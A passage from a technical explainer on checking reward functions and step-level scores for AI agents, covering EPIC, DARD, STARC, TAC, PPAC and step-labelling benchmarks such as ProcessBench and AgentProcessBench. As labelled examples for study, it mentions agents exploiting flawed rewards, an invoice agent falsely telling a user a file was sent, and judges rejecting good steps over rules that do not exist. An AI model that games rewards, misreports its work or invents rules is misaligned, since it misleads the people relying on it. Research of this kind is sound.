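| Keep the final | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The shaping is gone, and the first candidate is now exactly twice the true reward. EPIC's second step removes the difference in scale. It computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, which specifies the transitions to compare and the weight of each. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

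With equal weights, the first candidate has a correlation of 1 with the true reward and a distance of 0. The second has a correlation of 0 and a distance of 0.71. A distance of 1, the maximum, means the canonical rewards are perfectly negatively correlated.

### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. If π_A and π_B are optimal for rewards R_A and R_B, then

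regret under R_A ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions (a second version covers continuous ones). It also assumes that the coverage distribution includes every transition the two optimal policies make. K measures how well the distribution covers these transitions. It must be large enough that K times a transition's coverage probability is at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step. If the distribution omits one of these transitions, no K is large enough and the guarantee does not hold. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, which real training may not find.

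The bound can be very loose. In the file example, an agent that starts with the draft can earn a true return of 10, but switching forever earns only 5.3, so the regret is 4.7. With K = 4 and ‖R_A‖₂ taken as the root mean square of the rewards, the bound is 320. It drops below 10, the largest regret possible, only for distances below about 0.02. Still, the theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, including in environments where nobody has trained an agent.

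In one small grid world, two rewards called Path and Cliff lead to the same best route if every move works as intended. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a safer route. EPIC detects this difference, giving a distance of 0.27 between the two rewards.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts training success by training agents to move around a wall to a goal, using either the true reward or one of several alternatives. They then measured the true return in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better, and each is an average of nine training runs.

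| Reward used in training | EPIC distance | Original maze | Changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage (designed to fool the metrics) | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

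The distance separates rewards that work from rewards that don't, but it predicts little about how rewards within each group compare. In the changed maze, for example, the preference-based reward produced a better agent than the true reward did. The Mirage reward was about as harmful as another reward more than twice as far from the true one.

The two rewards learned from demonstrations also show how much a downstream evaluation depends on which policy it uses. The learning method trains a policy alongside each reward, and those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The rewards failed only when Gleave and colleagues used them to train new agents from scratch.

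### Rare moves and impossible moves

Mirage gives extra reward near a false goal and equals the true reward everywhere else. The table shows its distance from the true reward when coverage comes from a mixture of random and expert behaviour. The distance falls to 0.017 with random behaviour alone and 0.00005 with expert behaviour alone, because neither policy visits the false goal often. Either choice would have ranked Mirage, the most deceptive reward, ahead of all the learned ones. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions.

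EPIC's canonical form also uses implausible transitions, because it draws S and S' independently and so pairs states that can't follow each other. For an office agent, these could include going straight from an unsearched mailbox to a sent email. Gleave and colleagues allowed this deliberately, since a transition that is impossible in one environment might be possible in another. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward has had no training on such transitions, so its scores for them can be arbitrary.

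Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose the next states:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

Here S' is a state that can follow s, and S'' is one that can follow s'. The last term still pairs an S' with an S'' that may not follow it, but these pairs are usually much closer to realistic transitions than EPIC's are.

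Wulfe and colleagues trained agents on two learned rewards in Reacher, a task with a simulated robot arm. The reward fitted to reward labels led to a return of 82.3, and the one learned from preferences led to 32.8. With coverage from random behaviour, EPIC placed the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the better one), while DARD ordered them correctly (0.064 for the worse and 0.050 for the better). With coverage from an expert, DARD was correct again and EPIC was wrong again. In a second environment, where an agent avoids bouncing balls, both metrics ordered the two rewards correctly, but EPIC's distances were almost equal (0.690 and 0.697). These results support the objection to EPIC, but they cover only one pair of realistic learned rewards in each of two environments.

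DARD needs an accurate model of the environment, and the environment must behave the same way after deployment. For a language-model agent, the environment model would have to predict the results of the agent's searches and programs, which is harder than predicting the position of a robot arm. DARD also works badly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison.

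### Bounding the worst case

Skalse and colleagues object to the form of EPIC's regret bound, which uses ‖R_A‖₂. They argue that regret should instead be measured against the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies. Shaping can increase ‖R_A‖₂ without changing that gap. In the file example, adding shaping to the doubled true reward raises the root mean square reward from 1.4 to 7.4, which makes the bound about five times as large for the same task.

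EPIC can also give a positive distance between rewards that rank all policies identically. For example, if an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either outcome has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. Switching between these rewards changes no policy's expected return, but EPIC's canonical form preserves the difference between them.

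Skalse and colleagues propose a family of pseudometrics called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Each converts the rewards to a canonical form that also averages over outcomes, divides by a measure of size and then computes a distance. One suitable canonical form is

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

where V gives the values of a fixed policy under the reward R, and S' is the random next state. This is shaping with a policy's values as the potential, which turns the reward into the advantage, as with the invoice agent. This version of STARC therefore compares two rewards through the advantages they imply for the same policy.

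A STARC distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds worst-case regret from above and below, relative to the gap between the highest and lowest achievable returns. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no reward distance can bound regret from below in every environment, since regret is always zero where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem because each of its distances is defined for a specific environment.

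In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric above. Skalse and colleagues calculated regret from optimal policies, so the test leaves out the difficulties of training. Keeping EPIC's canonical form but changing how size and distance were measured lowered the correlation to 0.052.

The theorems apply to exact distances, which are hard to compute in large environments. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, where the real distance is 0 and the maximum is 2. They attribute this to noise, since the calculation adds up absolute differences and so counts every error as positive. Their estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order, but estimation error can also make the ranking wrong. STARC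 is designed to give a shaped version of the true reward a distance of 0, but when Wang and colleagues applied it to HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they estimated 0.67 for a shaped version and 0.25 for a reward with an added, unrelated goal.

### What these distances miss in dense signals

Policy invariance is a reasonable requirement for checking whether two rewards describe the same goal. But dense signals are often meant to make the same goal easier to learn, and a distance that ignores shaping gives the same result for an excellent potential as for a worthless one. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, acknowledge this limitation of treating shaped rewards as equivalent.

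In Wulfe and colleagues' bouncing-balls environment, agents trained on the true reward had an average return of 9.6, while agents trained on a shaped version reached 12.0, even though the DARD distance between the two rewards is zero. Agents trained on the preference-based reward, at a distance of 0.11 from the true reward, also did better, with an average return of 10.8. Measuring this distance can help detect a signal that changes the goal, but it can't identify which signal agents would learn the goal from fastest.

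A signal can also rank actions perfectly and still be a poor reward. In the first invoice example, the Q-values along the direct route are 0.85, 1 and 1, for a total of 2.85. An attempt that opens the draft and then corrects the mistake has Q-values of 0.85, 0.25, 1 and 1, for a total of 3.10. An algorithm that maximised the sum would prefer the detour, even though the Q-values correctly rank the two files when the agent chooses between them. Researchers who apply a reward distance to step scores therefore need to compare the reward that training will maximise, including how it adds up the scores.

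### Comparing rewards when nobody knows the true one

EPIC, DARD and STARC can compare any two reward functions, but using them to judge whether a candidate is good requires the true reward, which developers seldom have. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other and looking for clusters, reasoning that a result reached by several methods is more likely to be right. Jenner and Gleave are more cautious, saying that EPIC can't show whether any of the learned rewards is correct. For instance, models trained on the same flawed labels could cluster tightly because they learned the same mistake.

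Disagreement between candidates is more informative than agreement. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if two candidates are 0.6 apart, at least one of them must be 0.3 or more from the true reward. The same inequality allows a carefully built proxy to stand in for the true reward, provided someone has established how far apart the two are. If the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is within 0.10 of the proxy, the candidate is within 0.15 of the true reward.

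People can often say which of two attempts is better without being able to write a reward function. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes use of this. It compares the order in which a candidate reward ranks complete attempts with a trusted order, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

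If a person ranks four invoice attempts and the candidate reward function swaps the middle two, five of the six pairs agree and TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. All the attempts must start in the same state so that shaping with a final potential of zero changes every total by the same amount and preserves the ranking. In earlier work, Gleave and colleagues correlated the returns of episodes with different starting states and found a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

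TAC uses only each attempt's total reward. An outcome reward that ranks the attempts correctly scores 1 without any information about individual steps. A dense signal with the same totals also scores 1, however badly it distributes credit within each attempt.

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (September 2026) evaluated rewards using TAC instead of the performance of trained policies. Their method uses language models to design a reward's features, then learns how to weight them from preferences between imagined attempts. They tested it on pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic. Training any policy on these tasks takes a lot of computation, and finding an optimal one is intractable because the tasks are long (up to 5,760 steps in the insulin task) and have continuous states. They also argue that TAC checks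 how a reward ranks all the attempts, whereas a trained policy shows only which behaviour ranked highest. Finally, they wanted to measure whether a reward matches the intended goal, not whether it is good for training policies.

The last reason is sound for their purpose, but it also means that a high TAC is little evidence of how useful a reward will be in training. Their evaluation also required training a policy on the true reward for each task. They collected 500 attempts from different stages of that training and used the true reward to rank them. This takes much less compute than training a policy on every candidate. However, an agent trained on a flawed candidate might exploit it in ways that never appeared among those 500 attempts, as with Mirage's false goal.

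### Building a ranking from expert data

Wang and colleagues' metric, PPAC (Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient), also needs no true reward. It starts from pairs of attempts in which one is preferred to the other, and turns them into a longer ranking of whole policies. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate an expert's Q-values from the preferred attempts.
2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected attempts.
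3. Improve that policy repeatedly by making actions with high expert Q-values more likely, and keep K of the resulting policies.
4. Sample attempts from each policy, rank the policies by their average return under the candidate reward, and compute the rank correlation with the order in which step 3 produced them.

The update in step 3 is

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(Â(s, a)/α)

where  is the expert's Q-value for the action minus the average of those Q-values under the current policy, and α controls the size of the change. Suppose the invoice agent has the draft open and swaps in the final invoice 25% of the time, and the expert's Q-values are 1 for swapping and 0 for sending the draft. With α = 1, the probability of swapping rises to 48%, 71% and 87% over three updates. A good candidate reward should give each of these policies a higher return than the one before.

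Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must find a key and open a door, and on HalfCheetah. They built five rewards meant to range from perfect to useless.

| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
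| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC separates the rewards in the intended order, while TAC gives the first four the same score. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing pairs is too coarse, but the problem seems to be the lack of variety in the attempts they gave TAC. These came from only two policies per task, one good and one mediocre, and the first four rewards can all distinguish them. On the more varied set of 500 attempts that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, TAC scores for different rewards included 0.27, 0.68, 0.79 and 0.94.

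The test also assumes that a small bonus makes a reward worse, but a small enough bonus might not change what an agent does. Wang and colleagues do not report training any agents on the five rewards, so their results show that PPAC can detect the added goal, but not that it predicts training performance.

The constant reward's strongly negative score in DoorKey is also suspicious. Wang and colleagues state that adding a constant to every reward leaves PPAC unchanged, so a constant reward should score the same as zero reward everywhere. The score is probably negative because better agents finish sooner and so collect the constant fewer times. If so, the claim would hold only when all attempts have the same length, which is rarely true of language-model agents.

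PPAC avoids training a policy on each candidate reward, but it still involves a lot of fitting. Estimating the expert's Q-values means alternating between fitting a Q-function and updating a policy. The method then needs the imitation policy, a series of improved policies and fresh attempts from each. The HalfCheetah settings use 50 pairs and 20 policies, so even one attempt per policy from each starting state comes to 1,000 attempts. This work is needed only once, because researchers can score the same attempts with any number of candidate rewards.

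The method also depends on every update improving the policy. Wang and colleagues state that exact updates do so in every state, but a small example suggests otherwise. Suppose an agent can ask a colleague to send an invoice, which works 90% of the time, or search for the file on its own. An expert who searches always picks the right file, but the agent picks it only 1% of the time. If the agent chooses each option equally often, it succeeds in 45.5% of attempts. After one update with α = 1, it searches 52.5% of the time but picks the right file in only 2.7% of searches, so its success rate falls to 44.2%. The update makes the agent more likely to take the expert's first step before it can reliably do the second. This can't have mattered much in the two test tasks, since the true reward scored at least 0.98, but that check requires a true reward.

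PPAC also assumes that the preferred attempts come from a single expert who is optimal under the true reward. Wang and colleagues argue that preferred attempts usually represent desirable behaviour, and that it is reasonable to treat them as expert when nothing more is known. The assumption was nearly true in their tests because they trained the experts on the true reward. It is also plausible for tasks that a skilled person can do almost perfectly. In ordinary preference data, however, "preferred" only means better than the alternative. For example, an attempt in which the invoice agent opens the draft but notices the mistake in time would be preferred to one in which it sends the draft. If PPAC treated the first attempt as optimal, its Q-values would favour opening the draft, and a reward that correctly penalised this detour could score lower.

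## How are step-by-step scores checked against labels?

To test whether a scorer can recognise a bad step, researchers collect attempts, have someone mark the steps as right or wrong, and count how often the scorer agrees. This requires only labels, whereas a reward distance such as EPIC requires a second reward function for comparison.

### Finding the first mistake

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind, and papers on mathematical PRMs still report results on it in 2026. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to Olympiad level (Omni-MATH). Models divide their text into steps differently, so a language model first split every solution into steps of similar size. Three people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise then looked for the earliest error in each solution. If they disagreed, up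 to two more people joined, and Zheng and colleagues kept the solution only if three people gave the same answer. They discarded about 30%, which may have included many of the hardest solutions.

The test only requires finding the first error because the steps after it are hard to label. If a solution wrongly gives x = 2 and then correctly doubles it to get 4, people can reasonably disagree about whether to label the doubling step correct.

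One problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The correct answer is 152. The solution's first two steps correctly state that cosine repeats every 360° and reduce 568° to 208°. The third step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, to turn cos 208° into cos 28°, so the label is the third step.

Suppose a PRM gives the first four steps scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.38 and 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the third step is the first to fall below it, which matches the label. A threshold of 0.3 would flag no error, and 0.95 would wrongly flag the second step. For some PRMs, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best result on the GSM8K part of the test. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) used the MATH part instead, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) fixed the threshold at 0.5 for its own method.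 Small differences in results between papers may come from this choice alone.

The final score combines two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer finds the exact first error, and the other is the share of sound solutions that it passes without complaint. Their harmonic mean is

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed) × (accuracy on sound) / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on sound)

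The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the share of errors a scorer locates and the share of sound solutions it passes, whereas the usual F1 score combines precision and recall. A scorer that locates 40% of the errors and passes 90% of the sound solutions gets 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 / 1.3 = 0.55. A scorer that never finds fault gets 0, although the plain average of its two rates would be 0.5.

Two scorers with nearly the same F1 can behave quite differently. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, further training raised a PRM's accuracy on flawed MATH solutions from 67.0% to 72.6% and lowered its accuracy on correct ones from 91.1% to 82.0%, but F1 only changed from 77.2 to 77.0. A developer who worries more about rewarding bad steps than about penalizing good ones would want to see both accuracies.

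In the original tests, Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 31.5 on average, GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. A month later, the Qwen team released PRMs that scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion). Among newer papers, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found a Qwen PRM from that release the strongest in its comparison, and *GPRM* (2026) uses GPT-4o and o1-mini as its proprietary judges, so we can learn little from these comparisons about how well the best current models find errors.

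*ProcessBench* doesn't record which kinds of mistakes a scorer misses. To test this, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* from correct solutions in PRM800K. They had GPT-4o rewrite most of the solutions to contain a particular flaw, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition, a confident falsehood or a redundant step. Eight of the nine categories cover such flaws, and the ninth tests whether a scorer accepts several correct solutions to one problem. The set has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels.

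The best model scored 68.8 on the paper's normalised measure of error detection, compared with 83.8 for people. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 78.6 on confident falsehoods but only 50.4 on redundancy, where people scored 80.2. Training PRMs to spot false statements does little to teach them to penalise true but useless ones.

Asking GPT-4o to make mistakes on purpose gives enough examples of each type, but these may differ from the mistakes that models make naturally. Volunteers checked 10% of the examples and judged just over 92% of GPT-4o's changes to be correct and reasonable, so several hundred of the 6,216 problems may have a faulty label.

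### Labelling what agents do

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends step labels to agents that use tools. It contains 200 tasks, 50 from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles), GAIA (open research on the web), BFCL (multi-step tool calls) and τ²-Bench (customer service under a company's rules). Five models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted every task, producing 1,000 attempts with 8,509 steps in total. A step here is one message from the agent, including any tool call.

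Each step has one of three labels:

- +1 for a correct step that clearly advances the task
- 0 for a reasonable step with little or unclear effect, such as opening a valid link that returns an error
- −1 for a wrong or harmful step, such as inventing evidence, breaking a rule or repeating a failed action unchanged

After a step is labeled −1, every later step that depends on the mistake is also labeled −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

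Two people labelled each attempt independently and settled their differences by discussion. They agreed on 89.1% of steps before the discussion. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most steps are correct and two people who usually answer "correct" will often match. Cohen's κ adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fan and colleagues report a κ of 0.767, which implies chance agreement of about 53%. The annotators achieved roughly three quarters of the agreement possible beyond chance. The rule about later steps probably affects this figure too, since two people who agree on the first mistake will tend to agree on the steps that follow from it.

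Annotators could also see labels from three language models while they worked, which may have influenced their own. Their final labels matched each model only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so they weren't simply copying. Fan and colleagues also had a separate group label 100 attempts without this help, and the new labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. They take this as a sign that the model labels mainly made the work easier. The five-point drop could also come from some anchoring on the models' answers, and the check can't separate these explanations.

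Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to label the same steps, and measured the share of steps each model labelled correctly and the share of attempts in which it found the first −1 or correctly found none.

| Judge | Steps correct (%) | First error correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
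| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, not thinking | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |

Going by the average lengths and label shares that Fan and colleagues report, about 63% of the steps are labeled +1, so a judge that always answered +1 would score about 63% in the first column. Eight of the eleven open models scored lower. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best score in the table is not an upper limit.

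Judges tend to give +1 to steps that deserve a lower label. They have the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often mark +1. They also overlook small factual errors in long texts, miss repeated failures and faulty tool calls, and sometimes reject good steps because of rules that don't exist. All these problems get worse on long attempts. On the longest quarter of attempts in each benchmark, accuracy in finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points.

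### Why exploration is hard to label

Suppose the invoice agent searches the mailbox, opens the draft, sends it and tells the user that the final invoice has gone out. Reasonable labels for these four steps are +1, 0, −1 and −1. One judge scores them +1, +1, −1 and −1, and another scores them +1, −1, −1 and −1. Both judges get three of the four steps right and differ only on opening the draft, but only the first correctly identifies sending the draft as the first error.

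People could disagree about that step as well. The agent had to open a file to get its date, so opening the draft was sensible. But the step was avoidable if looking in the invoice folder first would have turned up the right file. If the agent had gone back because of the date, opening the draft would look more like useful checking. The label depends on what information the agent had, what else it could have done and what it did next.

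Mathematical steps are usually easier to judge. The claim that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) is false whatever the solver writes next, and judges don't need to ask whether another claim would have been more useful. Fan and colleagues note that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only from its later effects, yet they instruct judges to use only the information available at the time. This is fair to the agent, but it leaves judges without evidence that would settle many doubtful cases.

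One way to avoid the problem is to label fewer steps. CUARewardBench, a test for agents that operate desktop software, labels only key good and bad actions, according to *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026). That should make the labels more reliable, but it leaves out the ordinary steps that make up much of an attempt.

### People, judges and continuations

Step labels can come from people, a judging model or sampled continuations. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares PRMs trained on labels from each source. The labels from the judging model and the continuations cover the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels come from PRM800K, which is smaller and covers only MATH problems.

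| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Errors found, Omni-MATH (%) | Sound solutions passed, Omni-MATH (%) | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 65.9 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 64.9 |

Training on human labels led to the best error detection, with less than a third of the data. On the hardest problems, the PRM trained on continuations missed most errors and also flagged errors in almost half of the error-free solutions.

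Continuations can give a wrong step a high score or a correct step a low one. Suppose a problem asks for 16/64 in its simplest form, and a solution includes the step "Cancel the 6 on the top and the bottom, which leaves 1/4." You can't cancel digits like that, but the answer happens to be right. Every continuation from this step will give 1/4, so the step gets a perfect score. A person would mark it wrong, and so should a competent judge.

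A continuation can also repair a mistake. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each step and, in one version, labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. The invoice agent recovers from an open draft 25% of the time, so this rule would label opening the draft as correct with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%.

On a hard problem, the rule can label a correct step as wrong. If the model finishes the problem from a correct step only 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail with a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%. Requiring more successful continuations would catch more mistakes that the model later repairs, but it would also reject more correct steps. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the resulting PRMs got worse at both finding errors and choosing answers.

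Whether these labels are mistakes depends on what the score is for. Zhang and colleagues want a PRM to judge whether the current step is correct. If the score is instead meant to estimate future success, 0.25 is exactly right for having the draft open.

Judging models make different mistakes. They don't depend on luck in later steps, but they can't reliably flag an error they don't understand. The PRM trained on the judge's labels passed 99.0% of sound solutions on GSM8K and found only 44.0% of the errors, so it may have learned to be lenient. (The PRM trained on human labels found 53.1%.)

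The two automatic sources work better together. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the judge and the continuations agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used this filter for the PRMs they released.

### Why choosing the best of N is an indirect test

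Before tests like *ProcessBench*, developers mostly evaluated PRMs by best-of-N, which avoids many of the confounders in training comparisons. But best-of-N measures only whether the chosen solution has the right answer, and a solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps. Among the *ProcessBench* solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contain an error for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

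Suppose a model produces two solutions to the fraction problem. One cancels the sixes and gets 1/4, and the other divides incorrectly and gets 1/3. A perfect process scorer gives both a low score and has to choose at random, so it picks the right answer half the time. A scorer that ignores the steps and identifies the right answer picks it every time. Best-of-N therefore favours the second scorer, even though the first is better at judging steps.

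In the table above, the three PRMs rank in opposite order on best-of-8 and on *ProcessBench*. I wouldn't put much weight on the best-of-8 order, because the PRMs are only one point apart and about two thirds of the gap between first and last comes from a single benchmark, Minerva Math. The more important result is that a 16-point difference in finding errors brought no visible benefit in choosing answers.

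Best-of-8 alone can make two very different scorers look nearly interchangeable. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome scorer that gives each whole solution one score, reached 68.9% on best-of-8, almost level with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM at 69.3%. On *ProcessBench*, the outcome scorer got 38.9 and the PRM got 78.3.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the 521 *ProcessBench* solutions with a right answer and a flawed step. Math-Shepherd's PRM located the error in 13.9% of these, averaged over the four problem sets, and none of the PRMs from other teams exceeded 28%. The new Qwen PRMs reached 53.9% and 58.1%. Four of the older PRMs gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score decides which solution wins, these PRMs often choose by the answer rather than the reasoning, although a low final score can be correct, since a wrong answer is an error.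 Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers tuning PRMs for best-of-N. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a PRM with and without such tuning.

Best-of-N also requires a rule for turning step scores into one number. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score for PRMs trained on continuations, because it estimates the chance of success given all the steps so far. Their detailed results don't clearly support this recommendation. For three published PRMs of this type, multiplying the step scores did slightly better than taking the last one (64.2% against 64.1%, 64.2% against 63.9%, and 64.9% against 63.1%).

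Best-of-N is still a direct test for a developer who wants to choose among finished attempts, and step labels can help with that choice. Fan and colleagues had five models judge eight attempts at each GAIA question. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, choosing the first attempt it considered successful gave 56.6% accuracy, and using the step labels to choose among the attempts it considered successful gave 64.2%. Adding the step labels improved accuracy with all five judges, but the percentages all fit a set of 53 questions, so the gains amount to between one and eight questions.

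### When the scoring set-up changes the verdict

A judge's agreement with labels is also specific to the prompt used. In *Agent Step Value*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether a step that looks helpful under one scoring set-up still looks helpful under another. They used 100 biomedical questions, each with four possible answers, and had an agent answer them by searching PubMed, a database of medical papers. Each attempt had 11 steps.

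They scored a step by how much it raised a language model's confidence in the correct answer:

gain = log(p_after / (1 − p_after)) − log(p_before / (1 − p_before))

Here p is the probability that the scoring model gives to the correct answer. In the direct set-up, the model sees the agent's current state. In the other, it also sees a short text that another model wrote about that state. Nothing about the agent's step changes. Zhang and Li illustrate the possible effect with these numbers, to which the probabilities correspond:

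| Set-up | Before the search | After the search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.2 (45%) | +0.4 (60%) | +0.6 |
| With added text | +0.5 (62%) | +0.1 (52%) | −0.4 |

The same search is helpful in the first row and harmful in the second. In the real data, the direction of the gain differed between the two set-ups in 48.3% of comparisons. When Zhang and Li repeated the scoring without changing the set-up, the direction differed in only 0.3%. Random variation in the scorer therefore can't explain the difference between set-ups, and running the same prompt several times wouldn't have revealed it.

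The disagreements were split almost evenly between the two directions, so the added text didn't lower every gain. The average gain was +0.163 in the direct set-up and −0.160 with the added text, but this reversal depended on which answer options were correct most often. When Zhang and Li gave the four options equal weight, the direct average was close to zero. Counting only the direction of each gain also treats tiny gains the same as large ones, and some of the 11 steps, such as planning, may barely affect the answer.

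For searches, Zhang and Li found a likely cause. In 97 of 100 cases, the added text included a claim of support for at least one specific answer before the agent had retrieved anything. Such a claim can raise the scorer's confidence before the search, leaving less room for the real evidence to raise it. When they told the writing model to use only the evidence available to it, the unsupported claims disappeared, and the average gain among the 65 searches that found evidence rose from −1.915 to +3.894. This follow-up used longer texts than the main experiment, so the same cause may not account for all of the 48.3%. The study also covers only one agent workflow.

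A developer who checks a prompted judge against labels should use the same prompt, context and way of reading out the score as in training, because a good result with one set-up is weak evidence about another.

### Correct steps that make no progress

Training also needs a measure of how much each step helps, and a scorer can match correctness labels perfectly without providing one. The invoice agent could restate its task, list the same folder twice and note that March comes before April. None of these steps is an error, so a scorer that checks only for errors would give them full marks. The neutral label in *AgentProcessBench* and the redundancy category in *PRMBench* cover some of these cases, but neither measures how much a useful step helps.

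*ProcessLight* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the accuracy and influence of each reasoning step separately when training a model to control traffic lights. It checks the step's claims against the traffic data, then removes the step and measures how much the probabilities of the final actions change. For example, a true statement about an empty lane can pass the first check even if removing it barely changes those probabilities.

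Correctness labels also don't show which of two acceptable actions is better. Searching the invoice folder and searching the mailbox are both sensible first steps, and an annotator could fairly give each +1. But the agent succeeds in 85% of attempts after searching the folder and 55% after searching the mailbox.

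## How well do dense signals rank actions by their long-run value?

Q-values capture the differences between acceptable actions that correctness labels miss. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues' QVal test checks whether a signal ranks actions in the same order as the Q-values of a strong reference policy.

To run such a test, researchers collect states and possible actions, find each action's Q-value, score the same actions with the signal, and compare the two rankings. In a small simulated environment, a program can calculate exact Q-values by working backwards from the end, as with the invoice agent. In other environments, researchers usually have to estimate Q-values from sampled continuations, but they can reuse the same estimates to test every signal.

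### Prompted judges did best

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 21 methods from seven families, including confidence, self-distillation and embedding similarity. They ran more than 1,200 evaluations across four environments and six open-weight models. Simple prompting consistently beat recent specialised methods, and methods from the same family got similar results. Both findings held across model sizes, environments and forms of observation.

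*SignalBench* reports the same numbers of methods, environments, models and evaluations as QVal, and its conclusions are almost identical. It is probably the same study under another title, so their agreement shouldn't count as a replication. The 1,200 evaluations also aren't independent, because they share four environments. They are good evidence about those environments, but a different family could still do best in a fifth.

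The finding is also relative. A prompted judge can beat every competitor and still rank many actions wrongly.

A likely reason for the result is that a prompted judge estimates how promising an action is, which is nearly what the test measures. Other signals measure something else and are useful only to the extent that it correlates with long-run value. Confidence measures what the policy tends to do, so it ranks bad actions highly if the policy often takes them. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* shows a related problem in a customer-service agent, which gave low probabilities to correct tool calls, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary sentences. A confidence score would therefore penalise those calls.

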